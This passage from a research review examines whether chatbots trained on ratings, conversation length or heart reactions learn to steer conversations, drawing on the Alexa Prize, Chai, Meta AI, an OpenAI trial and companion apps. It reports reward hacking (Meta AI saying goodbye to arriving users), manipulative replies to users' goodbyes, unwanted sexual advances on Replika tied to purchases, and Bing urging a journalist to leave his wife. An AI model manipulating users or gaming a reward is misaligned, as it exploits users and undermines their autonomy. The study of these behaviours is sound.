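The researchers then changed the instructions for two of the models. Some instructions told the assistant to push a particular option, keep the conversation going or make the user more dependent. These raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score for creating dependence, which includes deliberately prolonging the interaction, by 0.70. Instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered it by 1.41. Neither kind of instruction much affected how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

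Even the standard prompt gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a hidden target, which weakens Yue and colleagues' suggestion that the model tends to manipulate spontaneously. The simulated user's instructions also gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant touched on one of its weaknesses, so the measure of resistance partly reflects those instructions rather than the assistant's influence.

A high *CogManip* score is therefore evidence about steering that a developer requests in a system prompt. It is not evidence that a model learned to steer from ratings. In the booking experiment, the prompt contained no instruction to talk anyone out of a trip, and it stayed the same while the assistant's behaviour changed.

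## Live tests of chatbots tuned on ratings, length and reactions

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot can learn a habit, but not whether real people would reward it. Developers tested chatbots on real users well before ChatGPT, and some early systems had components used only to choose the next topic.

### Socialbots that chose the next topic

In the Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon launched in 2016, university teams built "socialbots" for casual conversation. Customers who asked Alexa to chat reached one of the competing bots at random and could stop whenever they liked. Amazon then asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about talking to that bot again. The goal was a conversation that lasted 20 minutes and earned at least a 4. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) report in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* that the average rating in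 2018 was 3.61 and the median conversation lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds. Length was also a common measure outside the competition. Irvine and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce for the practice of judging chatbots by turns per conversation.

A socialbot has to suggest topics, because many people who ask a device to chat have nothing particular in mind. Saha, Das and colleagues (2021) found in *Proto* that users of their bot tended to give short, bland answers and left it to keep the conversation going, which it did mainly by asking questions. Another team, Iris, trained a model to predict which topic a user would want next. Khatri and colleagues report that it was more accurate than suggesting popular topics at random.

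*Athena 2.0* (Patil, Reed and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail how a bot from the University of California, Santa Cruz, managed topics. One component decided when to change the topic. Another chose the new topic or gave the user a menu of three topics they hadn't discussed yet. Athena's general rule was to talk about whatever the user was talking about. It often changed the topic because it had lost track of the current one or had nothing suitable to say about it.

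Athena also stored what users told it about themselves. If a user mentioned liking pasta, Athena might later say that it remembered their interest in food and would like to talk about that. In a live A/B test, choosing topics this way led to significantly higher ratings than Athena's default method. Two more tests examined questions such as whether the user would rather spend time in the mountains or at the beach. Conversations with these questions were longer and received higher ratings.

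These tests show that the choice of topic can affect what users reward, but most of Athena's suggestions weren't steering. The user had asked for a chat, and offering to talk about food with someone who likes food helps provide one. Athena also didn't learn from ratings when to change the subject, because its developers wrote those rules by hand. However, a broader definition that counts every follow-up question would mean Athena was steering in nearly every reply.

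### Which topics earned the most

The Athena team also worked out which topics did best. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, analysed about 32,000 rated conversations. Each conversation had only one rating, so they estimated a score for topic $k$ from the rating and the number of exchanges spent on the topic:

$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{c} \text{rating}(c) \times \text{exchanges on } k \text{ in } c$$

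The sum runs over all conversations $c$. Movies ranked first. The researchers also tried a version that gave less weight to length and another that added the length of the user's utterances. The ranking changed little, except that hobbies rose from fifth to second in the latter version.

A sum like this favours topics that come up often. Suppose that 1,000 conversations each spend five exchanges on movies and get a rating of 3, while 100 conversations each spend ten on board games and get a 5. Movies score 15,000 and board games 5,000, even though the board game discussions were longer and rated higher. Patil and colleagues used averages instead and found that board games had the highest ratings, followed by hobbies, while music had the longest discussions, at 16.4 turns. Which topics are reward-rich therefore depends on which reward is used and whether it is summed or averaged. In both analyses,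 a topic's score also reflects everything else that happened in the conversation, and the high ratings for board games may partly reflect who discusses them, since people who do so for several turns probably already like them.

Ratings and conversation length were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.134, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with two conversations of 41 exchanges each, both held with students because the competition's rules barred publishing customers' conversations. In the first, the user talked happily about comic books and gave a rating of 5. In the second, Athena asked about the cast of *Black Panther*, the user said "i don't care", and Athena then asked about the director. That user gave a rating of 1, even though movies were Athena's top-scoring topic.

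Walker and colleagues nevertheless suggest that length may be the more reliable measure for training dialogue systems automatically. They point out that ratings are subjective, and that people who are free to leave talk at length only if they are engaged. Their models also predicted length far better than ratings, explaining up to 97.5% of the variation in length but only 13.5% of the variation in ratings. But length could be easy to predict and still be the wrong reward, as the *Black Panther* conversation suggests. The team planned to have Athena consider predicted length when choosing what to do next, which would have given it an incentive to favour topics that keep people talking. Its handwritten rules gave it no such incentive.

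Several observations from the competition suggest that crude steering would have lowered a bot's ratings. Saha and colleagues noticed that their bot got higher ratings when users could control it more easily, for instance by changing the topic or returning to an earlier one. The bot asked every few turns whether the user wanted to stay on the subject, but the team avoided ending every reply with a question because that could spoil the experience. Walker and colleagues list "you ask a lot of questions" among the complaints. Amazon's annotators, who labelled about 15,000 conversations, judged among other things whether each reply stayed on the user's topic. None of these observations suggests that gentle steering toward subjects the user already likes would lower ratings.

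### Choosing the replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues used the app to test their method of choosing among candidate replies from a version of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) fine-tuned on novels. They trained the reward model on users' behaviour in 50 million partial conversations and tried different definitions of a good reply, including that the user kept talking and that the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply.

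The two main results, conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, come from different tests. The researchers usually measured length over about twelve hours. To measure retention, they assigned new users to different versions of the chatbot, in groups of at least 10,000, and checked how many were still using the app after 30 days. The table shows results from one 30-day test, comparing the chatbot with each of three reward models to the same chatbot without one.

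| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model with the largest gain in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the figure in the first row is probably lower than the others. A chatbot that prolongs a conversation may therefore be less likely to bring the user back the following month than one that gives fewer bad replies.

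Irvine and colleagues did not analyse the topics or tone of the longer conversations, so the reward model might have been choosing more romantic replies, more suspenseful ones or just more coherent ones. There is some evidence for coherence. GPT-J was a weak model by today's standards, and much of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting its worst replies. Reward models that predicted a rating of at least two or three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9–10%, while one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. Length also depends on factors unrelated to content, since adding a two-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 6%.

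Selection could nevertheless change the subject without any retraining. Suppose that the chatbot turns to intimacy in a fraction $p$ of its candidate replies, and that the reward model always scores such a reply highest. With $N$ candidates, the share of sent replies that turn to intimacy is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If $p$ is 5%, the share rises to about 19% with four candidates and to 56% with sixteen. Most of the tests used four, and sixteen was the most the researchers tried. The share cannot exceed $N$ times the original rate, so selection amplifies a common habit much more easily than it creates a new one.

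The length figures also leave out the longest conversations, where such a habit might matter most. The researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This was sensible, because a few enormous ones would have made the averages unstable, but it excluded the people who were presumably most attached to their chatbots. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000.

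Irvine and colleagues released their models, the anonymised conversations and the labels. Other researchers could therefore use the reward model to compare pairs of replies to the same message, one that stays on the subject and one that turns to the user's feelings. Finding out what happened in the live tests would be harder, because researchers would need to know which version of the chatbot each user had.

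### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues came closest to a live test of whether reward changes how an assistant directs conversations. They randomly assigned users to three versions of Meta AI that differed only in the weight on the heart reward.

The team chose hearts from several possible signals, including thumbs up and thumbs down, partly because people who gave hearts were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week. The association was stronger for hearts than for thumbs up, and it remained after the researchers allowed for how much people had used the assistant on their first day. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return, since people who like the assistant may both give hearts and return.

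Hearts clustered in what the researchers call AI bonding, in recommendations and in personal writing, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. This supports the first of the three claims, that some topics earn more reward than others. The reward model learned the pattern well enough that its predictions for ten earlier versions of the assistant had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

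Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

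The 28% increase is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weaker, because it amounts to about 97 extra hearts in a million replies. The researchers treated every prompt as independent when they calculated its statistical significance, but one user can give many hearts, so the uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though they stayed about the same length. An automatic sentiment classifier confirmed the shift in tone. This is the kind of change that the theory most strongly predicts.

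Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a reward model and have no natural zero. As a rough translation, the comparison formula given earlier implies that with a gap of 0.25 points, an annotator would choose the reply from the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time, and with a gap of 0.07, about 52%. By this estimate, the smaller weight barely reduced helpfulness, while the larger one reduced it noticeably but not dramatically.

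### Learning to say goodbye

The heart reward also taught the assistant to end conversations. Replies containing "bye" became almost three times as common with the smaller weight and almost four times as common with the larger one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies as the version without the heart reward.

Some of the goodbyes made no sense. In one example, a user greets the assistant, and a high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the version with the larger weight says goodbye after every message. The researchers found that these goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear or made no definite request.

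The likely cause is a misleading correlation in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Many users in those conversations had presumably got what they came for and were leaving in a good mood. The reward model apparently learned to score the farewell itself highly, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye to users who had only just arrived.

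Answering a greeting with a farewell is steering, and the comparison between versions links it to the reward. User feedback therefore taught a live assistant to influence where conversations went, in this case toward ending. Most critics of engagement worry about the opposite, as when some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye by trying to make them stay.

The result would probably have been different if the reward had counted later turns. Han and colleagues scored each reply by itself, so a goodbye was not penalized for the hearts that later replies could have earned. Suppose an ordinary reply has a one in a thousand chance of earning a heart, and a goodbye has twice that chance but ends the conversation. The goodbye's extra chance equals that of one more ordinary reply. If later hearts count as much as immediate ones, the goodbye raises the expected number of hearts only if the user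 would otherwise have stayed for less than one more turn on average.

Asking "How have you been feeling lately?" might have reduced the assistant's reward in this study. In one published comparison, a user says that their day is going badly. The reply without the heart reward offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that scored higher for hearts leaves out that question, says that tough times are temporary and lists places to get help. This single example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fall in follow-up questions. Users may like a caring question but still reserve hearts for replies that comfort them.

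The researchers report visible reward hacking only in the version with the larger weight, because only that version said goodbye over and over. This seems to understate the problem in the version with the smaller weight, which already showed most of the total increase in "bye" and asked half as many follow-up questions as before. The change was obvious in the researchers' counts, but someone reading a few conversations might have missed it, since 98 replies in 100 did not contain the word.

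### Warmer conversations or different ones

The researchers used a language model to sort prompts by what the user was doing, and compared rates of heart reactions for the ten most common uses. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that the assistant moved people toward companionship, but it doesn't show that. The overall heart rate depends both on what people talk about and on how many hearts each subject earns:

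$$\text{heart rate} = \sum_k (\text{share of prompts about } k) \times (\text{heart rate for } k)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of prompts are about companionship and receive hearts 0.3% of the time, while the rest receive them 0.05% of the time, for an overall rate of 0.1%. That rate could rise by 28% in two ways. The assistant could get better at companionship, raising the rate there to 0.44% while the mix of topics stays the same. Or it could steer more conversations toward companionship without getting better at anything, so that companionship grows from 20% to about 31% of prompts.

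Steering between topics would change how common each use was. The appendix gives evidence that the rate of heart reactions changed within each use, but it does not report whether any use became more or less common, so the study can't show whether this steering happened. Meta could have checked with data it already had, by counting the prompts in each category for each version.

There are reasons to expect little or no difference. The training compared four replies to the same prompt, so any bonus for the subject of the prompt should have cancelled out. The assistant also asked fewer follow-up questions, which are an obvious way to introduce a new subject. But warmer replies could change the mix of topics even if the assistant never suggested one, because a user who gets a bubbly answer about a recipe may start talking about their day.

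### An engaging voice and more small talk

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers gave 2,539 people special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the assistant for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who completed the study had been randomly assigned to one of three versions of the assistant and one of three daily tasks, making nine groups of about 109 people.

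Two of the versions spoke, and the third used only text. The two voices ran on the same model and differed in a few lines of the system prompt. The engaging voice had instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice had instructions to be formal and efficient and to restrain its emotions. Some participants got a personal question to discuss each day, such as their most treasured memory, and others a practical one, such as how to budget. The rest could talk about anything.

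The participants with no set task matter most here, because the researchers did not choose their topics. One language model summarised each conversation in a sentence, and another sorted the summaries into 15 categories. Within this group, people with the engaging voice were significantly more likely to use ChatGPT for casual conversation and small talk, and less likely to use it for factual questions.

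The trial therefore gives direct evidence that an assistant's manner can change what people talk about. People did not choose the engaging voice, so those who received it should have been no fonder of small talk at the start than the others. However, more than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the study, and if the neutral voice drove away people who wanted to chat, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The researchers had registered their questions about loneliness and dependence in advance, but not the analysis of topics.

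Phang and colleagues did not record who started the small talk. The engaging voice might have asked about someone's weekend when they wanted a fact, which could be steering. Or people might have enjoyed chatting with it and started more conversations just to chat, with no change of subject in any of them. Sorting whole conversations into categories can't distinguish these possibilities.

Emotional language followed a different pattern from the topics. The researchers used automatic classifiers to look for signs such as pet names, personal questions and requests for comfort. The engaging voice showed more of these signs than the neutral voice, but its users did not clearly show more than the neutral voice's users, so people may have chatted more without confiding more. The result is therefore modest, because talking about the weather with a cheerful voice is much less intimate than the conversation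 in the spreadsheet example.

The same project shows that ordinary usage data can mislead. In nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most of the classifiers found emotional signs 3–10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where people could not choose their version, there was no clear sign that voice makes people emotional, and the text version showed more emotional signs than either voice. The researchers think people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

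Among participants with no set task, small talk was the main category whose share grew as total usage increased. Of the nine conditions, the engaging voice with no set task was the most common among the heaviest tenth of users. The first pattern doesn't show that small talk causes longer use, because people who like small talk may simply use the assistant more. But a reward based on time spent, if pooled across all users, would favour small talk either way.

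The researchers created the engaging voice with written instructions, not by training on rewards such as ratings, length or reactions, so the trial does not show whether training would have the same effect.

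## Companion apps: farewells, intimacy and sexual content

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai sell a relationship with a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their users may be looking for intimacy that would be out of place in a conversation about work, which makes steering harder to recognise. It is clearer when the user says goodbye and the chatbot tries to keep them talking, or when the user wants a friend and the chatbot turns the conversation to sex.

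### How companion apps earn money

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. The apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. At the time of the study, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, and all six apps except Flourish sold premium extras.

How a companion app makes money affects what it has reason to encourage. Advertising revenue depends on time in the app, so any subject that keeps people talking is useful. A subscription makes money only if the user stays from month to month, which makes attachment more valuable than one long conversation. Paid features can make intimacy the product. Replika's reviewers mention paying for a "romantic partner" setting and being offered a subscription of about $110 to see sexual images. Demand for romance is clearly high. Harvard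 Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites earlier research by De Freitas, which found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

Intimacy can therefore bring in money, but money affects what a model learns only if developers train on something connected to it, as Chai did when it rewarded replies that kept people writing. Heavy use does not guarantee income. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have very long sessions but lose most of their users over time. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and significant trouble earning revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

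### Replies to a goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to researchers because they show what the user wants, and they are also common. De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations with three chatbots for 60 parting phrases and found at least one in 11.5–23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest conversations on some of the chatbots. De Freitas told the Gazette that companies whose apps earn money from engagement will be tempted to exploit users' goodbyes.

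The researchers then tested 200 goodbyes on each of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers independently sorted the replies and agreed on nearly all of them. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", although no human users took part in the conversations.

PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

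The table shows how often each tactic appeared and its effect in later experiments. The last column gives how strongly people agreed, from 0 to 100, that they would consider leaving the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
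| The user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The chatbot will suffer | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| A hint at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, acted out in words | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
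| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. It is debatable whether all of these replies are manipulative. A polite host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest without meaning to stop them. But even if every reply that used only this tactic were harmless, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative.

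Most of the other tactics count as steering under this report's definition, because the user has asked to stop and the user's interests don't explain a plea to stay.

### What the tactics did to people

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults in total, although their summary gives 3,300. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot running on GPT-4, and then chose one of three scripted goodbyes. Each person received one of six replies at random. They could then end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

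Every tactic increased the number of messages and words, and the time people spent. The paper's headline result, a rise of up to 14 times, is for messages sent after the app hinted that it had more to say. Calculated the same way, words rose by about six times and time by about five. These multiples are large because hardly anyone writes after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint produced just over three extra messages and kept people about 80 seconds longer. People had to reply if they wanted to hear the "one more thing".

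Many people who kept writing were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters said again that they were leaving, 43% replied politely and 15% objected. After the chatbot pretended to grab one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening. A reward based on whether the user writes again would count all of these messages, including "You can't stop me", as successes for the chatbot.

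Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all the tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which fits with people sending short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increases. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. People who received it were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the conversation more.

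The tactics therefore work on strangers, but their effect on long-term users is less clear. The participants were paid, had no history with Jessie and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone with a real attachment might be more susceptible to guilt, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated how they would react. Restraint and claims of suffering made them much more likely to say they would leave the app or warn others about it. Agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 points to 37 for restraint and 31 for claims of suffering. Pressure to answer produced a smaller backlash. The hint did not significantly increase any of these measures, even though it had kept people talking longest.

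De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. But his participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they may have noticed it and not minded much.

These were reactions to an imagined app, so they may not predict whether people would delete a real one. If they do, rewarding a model for the next few minutes of use would encourage every tactic, while rewarding it for users returning the next month would discourage the harshest tactics but not the hint. Switching the reward from conversation length to retention would then remove only part of the problem.

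### Sexual advances on Replika

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched Google Play Store reviews of Replika for reports of unwanted sexual behaviour. From 154,315 English reviews posted between September 2017 and October 2023, they dropped the very short and very long ones and kept only negative reviews, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as possible complaints of sexual harassment, and human annotators rejected 240, leaving 800.

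Two researchers developed a set of 13 codes and tested it on successive samples until they agreed well enough, and one of them then coded the remaining reviews. A review could have several codes:

- In 22.1%, the chatbot persisted after the user had objected.
- In 13.2%, it sent or asked for unwanted photos.
- In 11.6%, or 93 reviews, users connected the advances to paid upgrades.
- In 10.6%, a safeguard failed, such as a downvote, a command to stop or the choice of a non-romantic relationship.
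- In 9.9%, the behaviour began very early in the conversation.

Another 39.6% gave too little detail to classify further. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

Reviewers who mentioned upgrades said that the chatbot became flirtatious or sent a blurred picture, and the app then offered a subscription to continue or see the image. One reviewer got this offer at the seventh message, from a chatbot that claimed to have missed them. Another had chosen "brother" as the relationship, hoping to prevent advances, but received them anyway.

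If these accounts are accurate, the advances are among the clearest examples of steering in a deployed product, because the users wanted something else, often said so, and were led toward a purchase. The chatbot might have learned to flirt from users' reactions, but someone had to build the feature that blurs its pictures and shows a payment screen.

The timing of the complaints also suggests that product decisions contributed to them. Complaints rose after Replika adopted more capable language models in 2020, and again around September 2022, when the app began sending selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when male avatars gained the same feature. (The paper gives the year as 2023, but its data end before then.) Complaints fell sharply after the developers restricted sexual features in early 2023. The peak came just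 before the press began covering the story, though news coverage might have encouraged some of the later complaints.

### What complaints can establish

A complaint is good evidence that the user did not want what happened, which may not be clear from a chat log. Hundreds of similar complaints over six years also make it very unlikely that the behaviour was a rare fault or that reviewers invented it.

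We can't tell from complaints how common the behaviour was. The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of the original collection, but most users never write a review, and Namvarpour and colleagues kept only negative ones. They also did not manually check most of the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had screened out. The true rate per conversation could be higher or lower than any figure calculated from the reviews.

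Short reviews also usually omit the messages that came before an advance. Some reviewers may have flirted first, or written something the model treated as flirting, although this is a poor explanation for advances in the first few messages.

Users also can't reliably tell what causes a chatbot's behavior. Some reviewers were certain that Replika's employees were typing the messages or watching through the camera, a belief the researchers attribute to the chatbot's false statements about itself. A reviewer who blames the flirting on the company's greed may be right, but would probably have written much the same if it had come from the model's training text.

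### Following an escalation and starting one

A chatbot steers a conversation toward intimacy only when it starts the escalation. One Replika reviewer reported an example, in which the chatbot sent a romantic selfie when the user was upset about a boyfriend. A chatbot that replies "I love you" to a user who said it first is following the user's lead, though this may do just as much harm if the user is lonely or unwell.

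*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measures following in general assistants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a student who wanted help with an algorithm and a widowed retiree trying out a tablet. Depending on the condition, the user gradually treated the assistant as conscious, became attached to it, depended on it for decisions, or did all three. In a control condition, the user did none of these. The simulated users were told to keep escalating even when the assistant objected.

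The researchers held 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. A judge model scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the user. Under combined pressure, six of the eight models encouraged the user significantly more than in the control condition. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all conditions, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for xAI's Grok 3 Fast.

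The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost identically but found the highest average to be 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the first judge. The judges also disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the simulated user and the first judge, which could have favoured Anthropic's models, but the similar ranking from an OpenAI judge makes this less of a concern.

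Models from the same company tended to behave alike regardless of size. Singh and colleagues reasonably suggest that companies' choices after pretraining matter more than size. Those choices include example replies and written principles as well as rewards, so the similarity need not come from training on users' reactions.

The benchmark deliberately excludes harm that the chatbot initiates, so a high score is not evidence of steering. But one of its seven signals is emotional content that the user did not invite, and the researchers have released all the transcripts. The 160 control conversations, in which the user never seeks closeness, would be a good place to look for assistants that initiate it.

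Interviews suggest that it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the user or the chatbot first made the conversation personal. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. All 18 gave interviews, and smaller groups kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or returned for a final interview. Most had begun with tasks such as work or study and moved to personal matters so gradually that they hardly noticed. One could not remember how the shift had started and noticed it only when a conversation became upsetting.

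This resembles the spreadsheet example, but the participants also had their own reasons to confide in a chatbot. They could not afford therapy, felt ashamed of needing help or did not want to burden their friends. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots for support, so the interviews can't show how many people with similar tasks never went on to confide in one.

Several participants blamed the chatbots for prolonging conversations. One complained that every chat ended with a series of questions, and another said that continued questions had made their distress worse. A third told the chatbot to stop asking questions and was annoyed when it replied that it wouldn't bother them any more. That reply is weak evidence of an attempt to prolong the conversation, because a chatbot normally answers every message. The participants suspected that companies wanted more engagement.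 Vecchione and colleagues largely agree, but did not examine how any of the chatbots had been trained.

### Reward, character, fiction or user

De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the farewell tactics come from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning. It is also unclear which of these led to the sexual advances, and several may have worked together.

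The most direct evidence for learning from reward concerns Replika. Eugenia Kuyda, its developer's chief executive, wrote that by August 2021 the app was using its own version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, a group more likely to start offensive conversations with chatbots. A model trained on all users' reactions could learn to flirt from those who liked it and then flirt with those who didn't. One person's downvotes would have little effect, which might explain why reviewers found downvoting useless. However, complaints had begun years before, so feedback can't be the whole cause.

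The farewells fit this explanation less well. The two most common tactics had the smallest effects on use, and the hint, which worked far better than the rest, made up only 16% of manipulative replies. If training had selected replies for keeping people in the app, the most effective tactic should be among the most common. Chai, whose researchers had published their reward for continued conversation in 2023, also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chai may have changed its methods by 2025 and regular users may respond differently from participants in an experiment. Training would also have had few chances to reinforce hints if the model rarely produced them to begin with.

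The characters' written personalities could explain many of the harsher replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues chose at random from the popular characters on the screen. A character written as a jealous boyfriend may well grab the user's arm at a goodbye, whatever reward the underlying model was trained on. Engagement could still matter if the apps promote the characters people talk to most, since this would spread possessive characters without changing the model. Replika offers each user a single companion, so its 31% is harder to explain this way. Flourish shows that a companion need not behave like this, but it differs from the other apps in purpose, business model and probably instructions, and the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

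Language models are also trained on many love stories and much science fiction. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, argue that chatbots draw on familiar story templates, such as the AI that falls in love with its user. Chai's early model would have been especially likely to do this because its developers had fine-tuned it on novels.

Their main example is a two-hour conversation in February 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a search assistant rather than a companion. Roose asked how the chatbot felt about its rules and encouraged it to imagine having other abilities. After he wrote that he trusted and liked it, the chatbot declared its love for him and later urged him to leave his wife. He tried to change the subject without success. When he then asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot returned to the neutral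 style of a search engine.

Roose partly led the escalation by supplying much of the emotional framing, but the chatbot introduced the romance and kept returning to it when he resisted. Roine and colleagues also argue that training for engagement taught chatbots to use such stories. Their close reading of transcripts can show that a conversation follows a familiar plot, but not why the model learned to follow it.

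A company could separate most of these causes with a fairly small experiment. It could send the same thousand goodbyes to its model before and after training on users' reactions, each time with and without the character's description. If the model pleaded only when given the description, the description would be the cause. If the pleading was already common before that training, the reward could at most have strengthened it.

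### The companies' replies and the court record

When WIRED asked the companies about the farewell study, Character.AI said that it had not reviewed the paper and would welcome working with regulators and lawmakers. Replika said that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks, and that it would examine the paper's methods and examples. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond, according to the extract in Briefly's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Replika described how it intends the product to work but did not explain why 62 of the companion's 200 replies did otherwise.

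Court cases in 2026 have made more of these conversations public, but the allegations mostly concern harm to users. In January, Character.AI settled five lawsuits alleging that its chatbot contributed to teenagers' suicides. In October, a newly unredacted complaint by Kentucky's attorney general alleged that the company's chatbots had encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the company has since added safety measures and that he could not reproduce the behaviour in his own tests. These allegations and settlements do not establish that training on engagement caused the chatbots' behaviour.

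Character.AI, which is in bankruptcy, plans to sell its app and data, including users' private conversations, for $32 million, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). A coalition of 40 attorneys general has asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The bankruptcy may determine what happens to the conversations, which could show whether the chatbots started intimate exchanges or followed users into them. To find out why, investigators would also need the characters' instructions and the company's training records.

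## What donated chat logs show

Users can give researchers their own conversations, without a company or a court having to release them. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people who requested their data from OpenAI, as European data protection law allows, and donated their ChatGPT histories for $5 each. The collection contains about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns, each made up of a prompt and a reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. Since these were existing histories, most participants probably wrote their messages without expecting researchers to read them.

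### Suggestions and uptake

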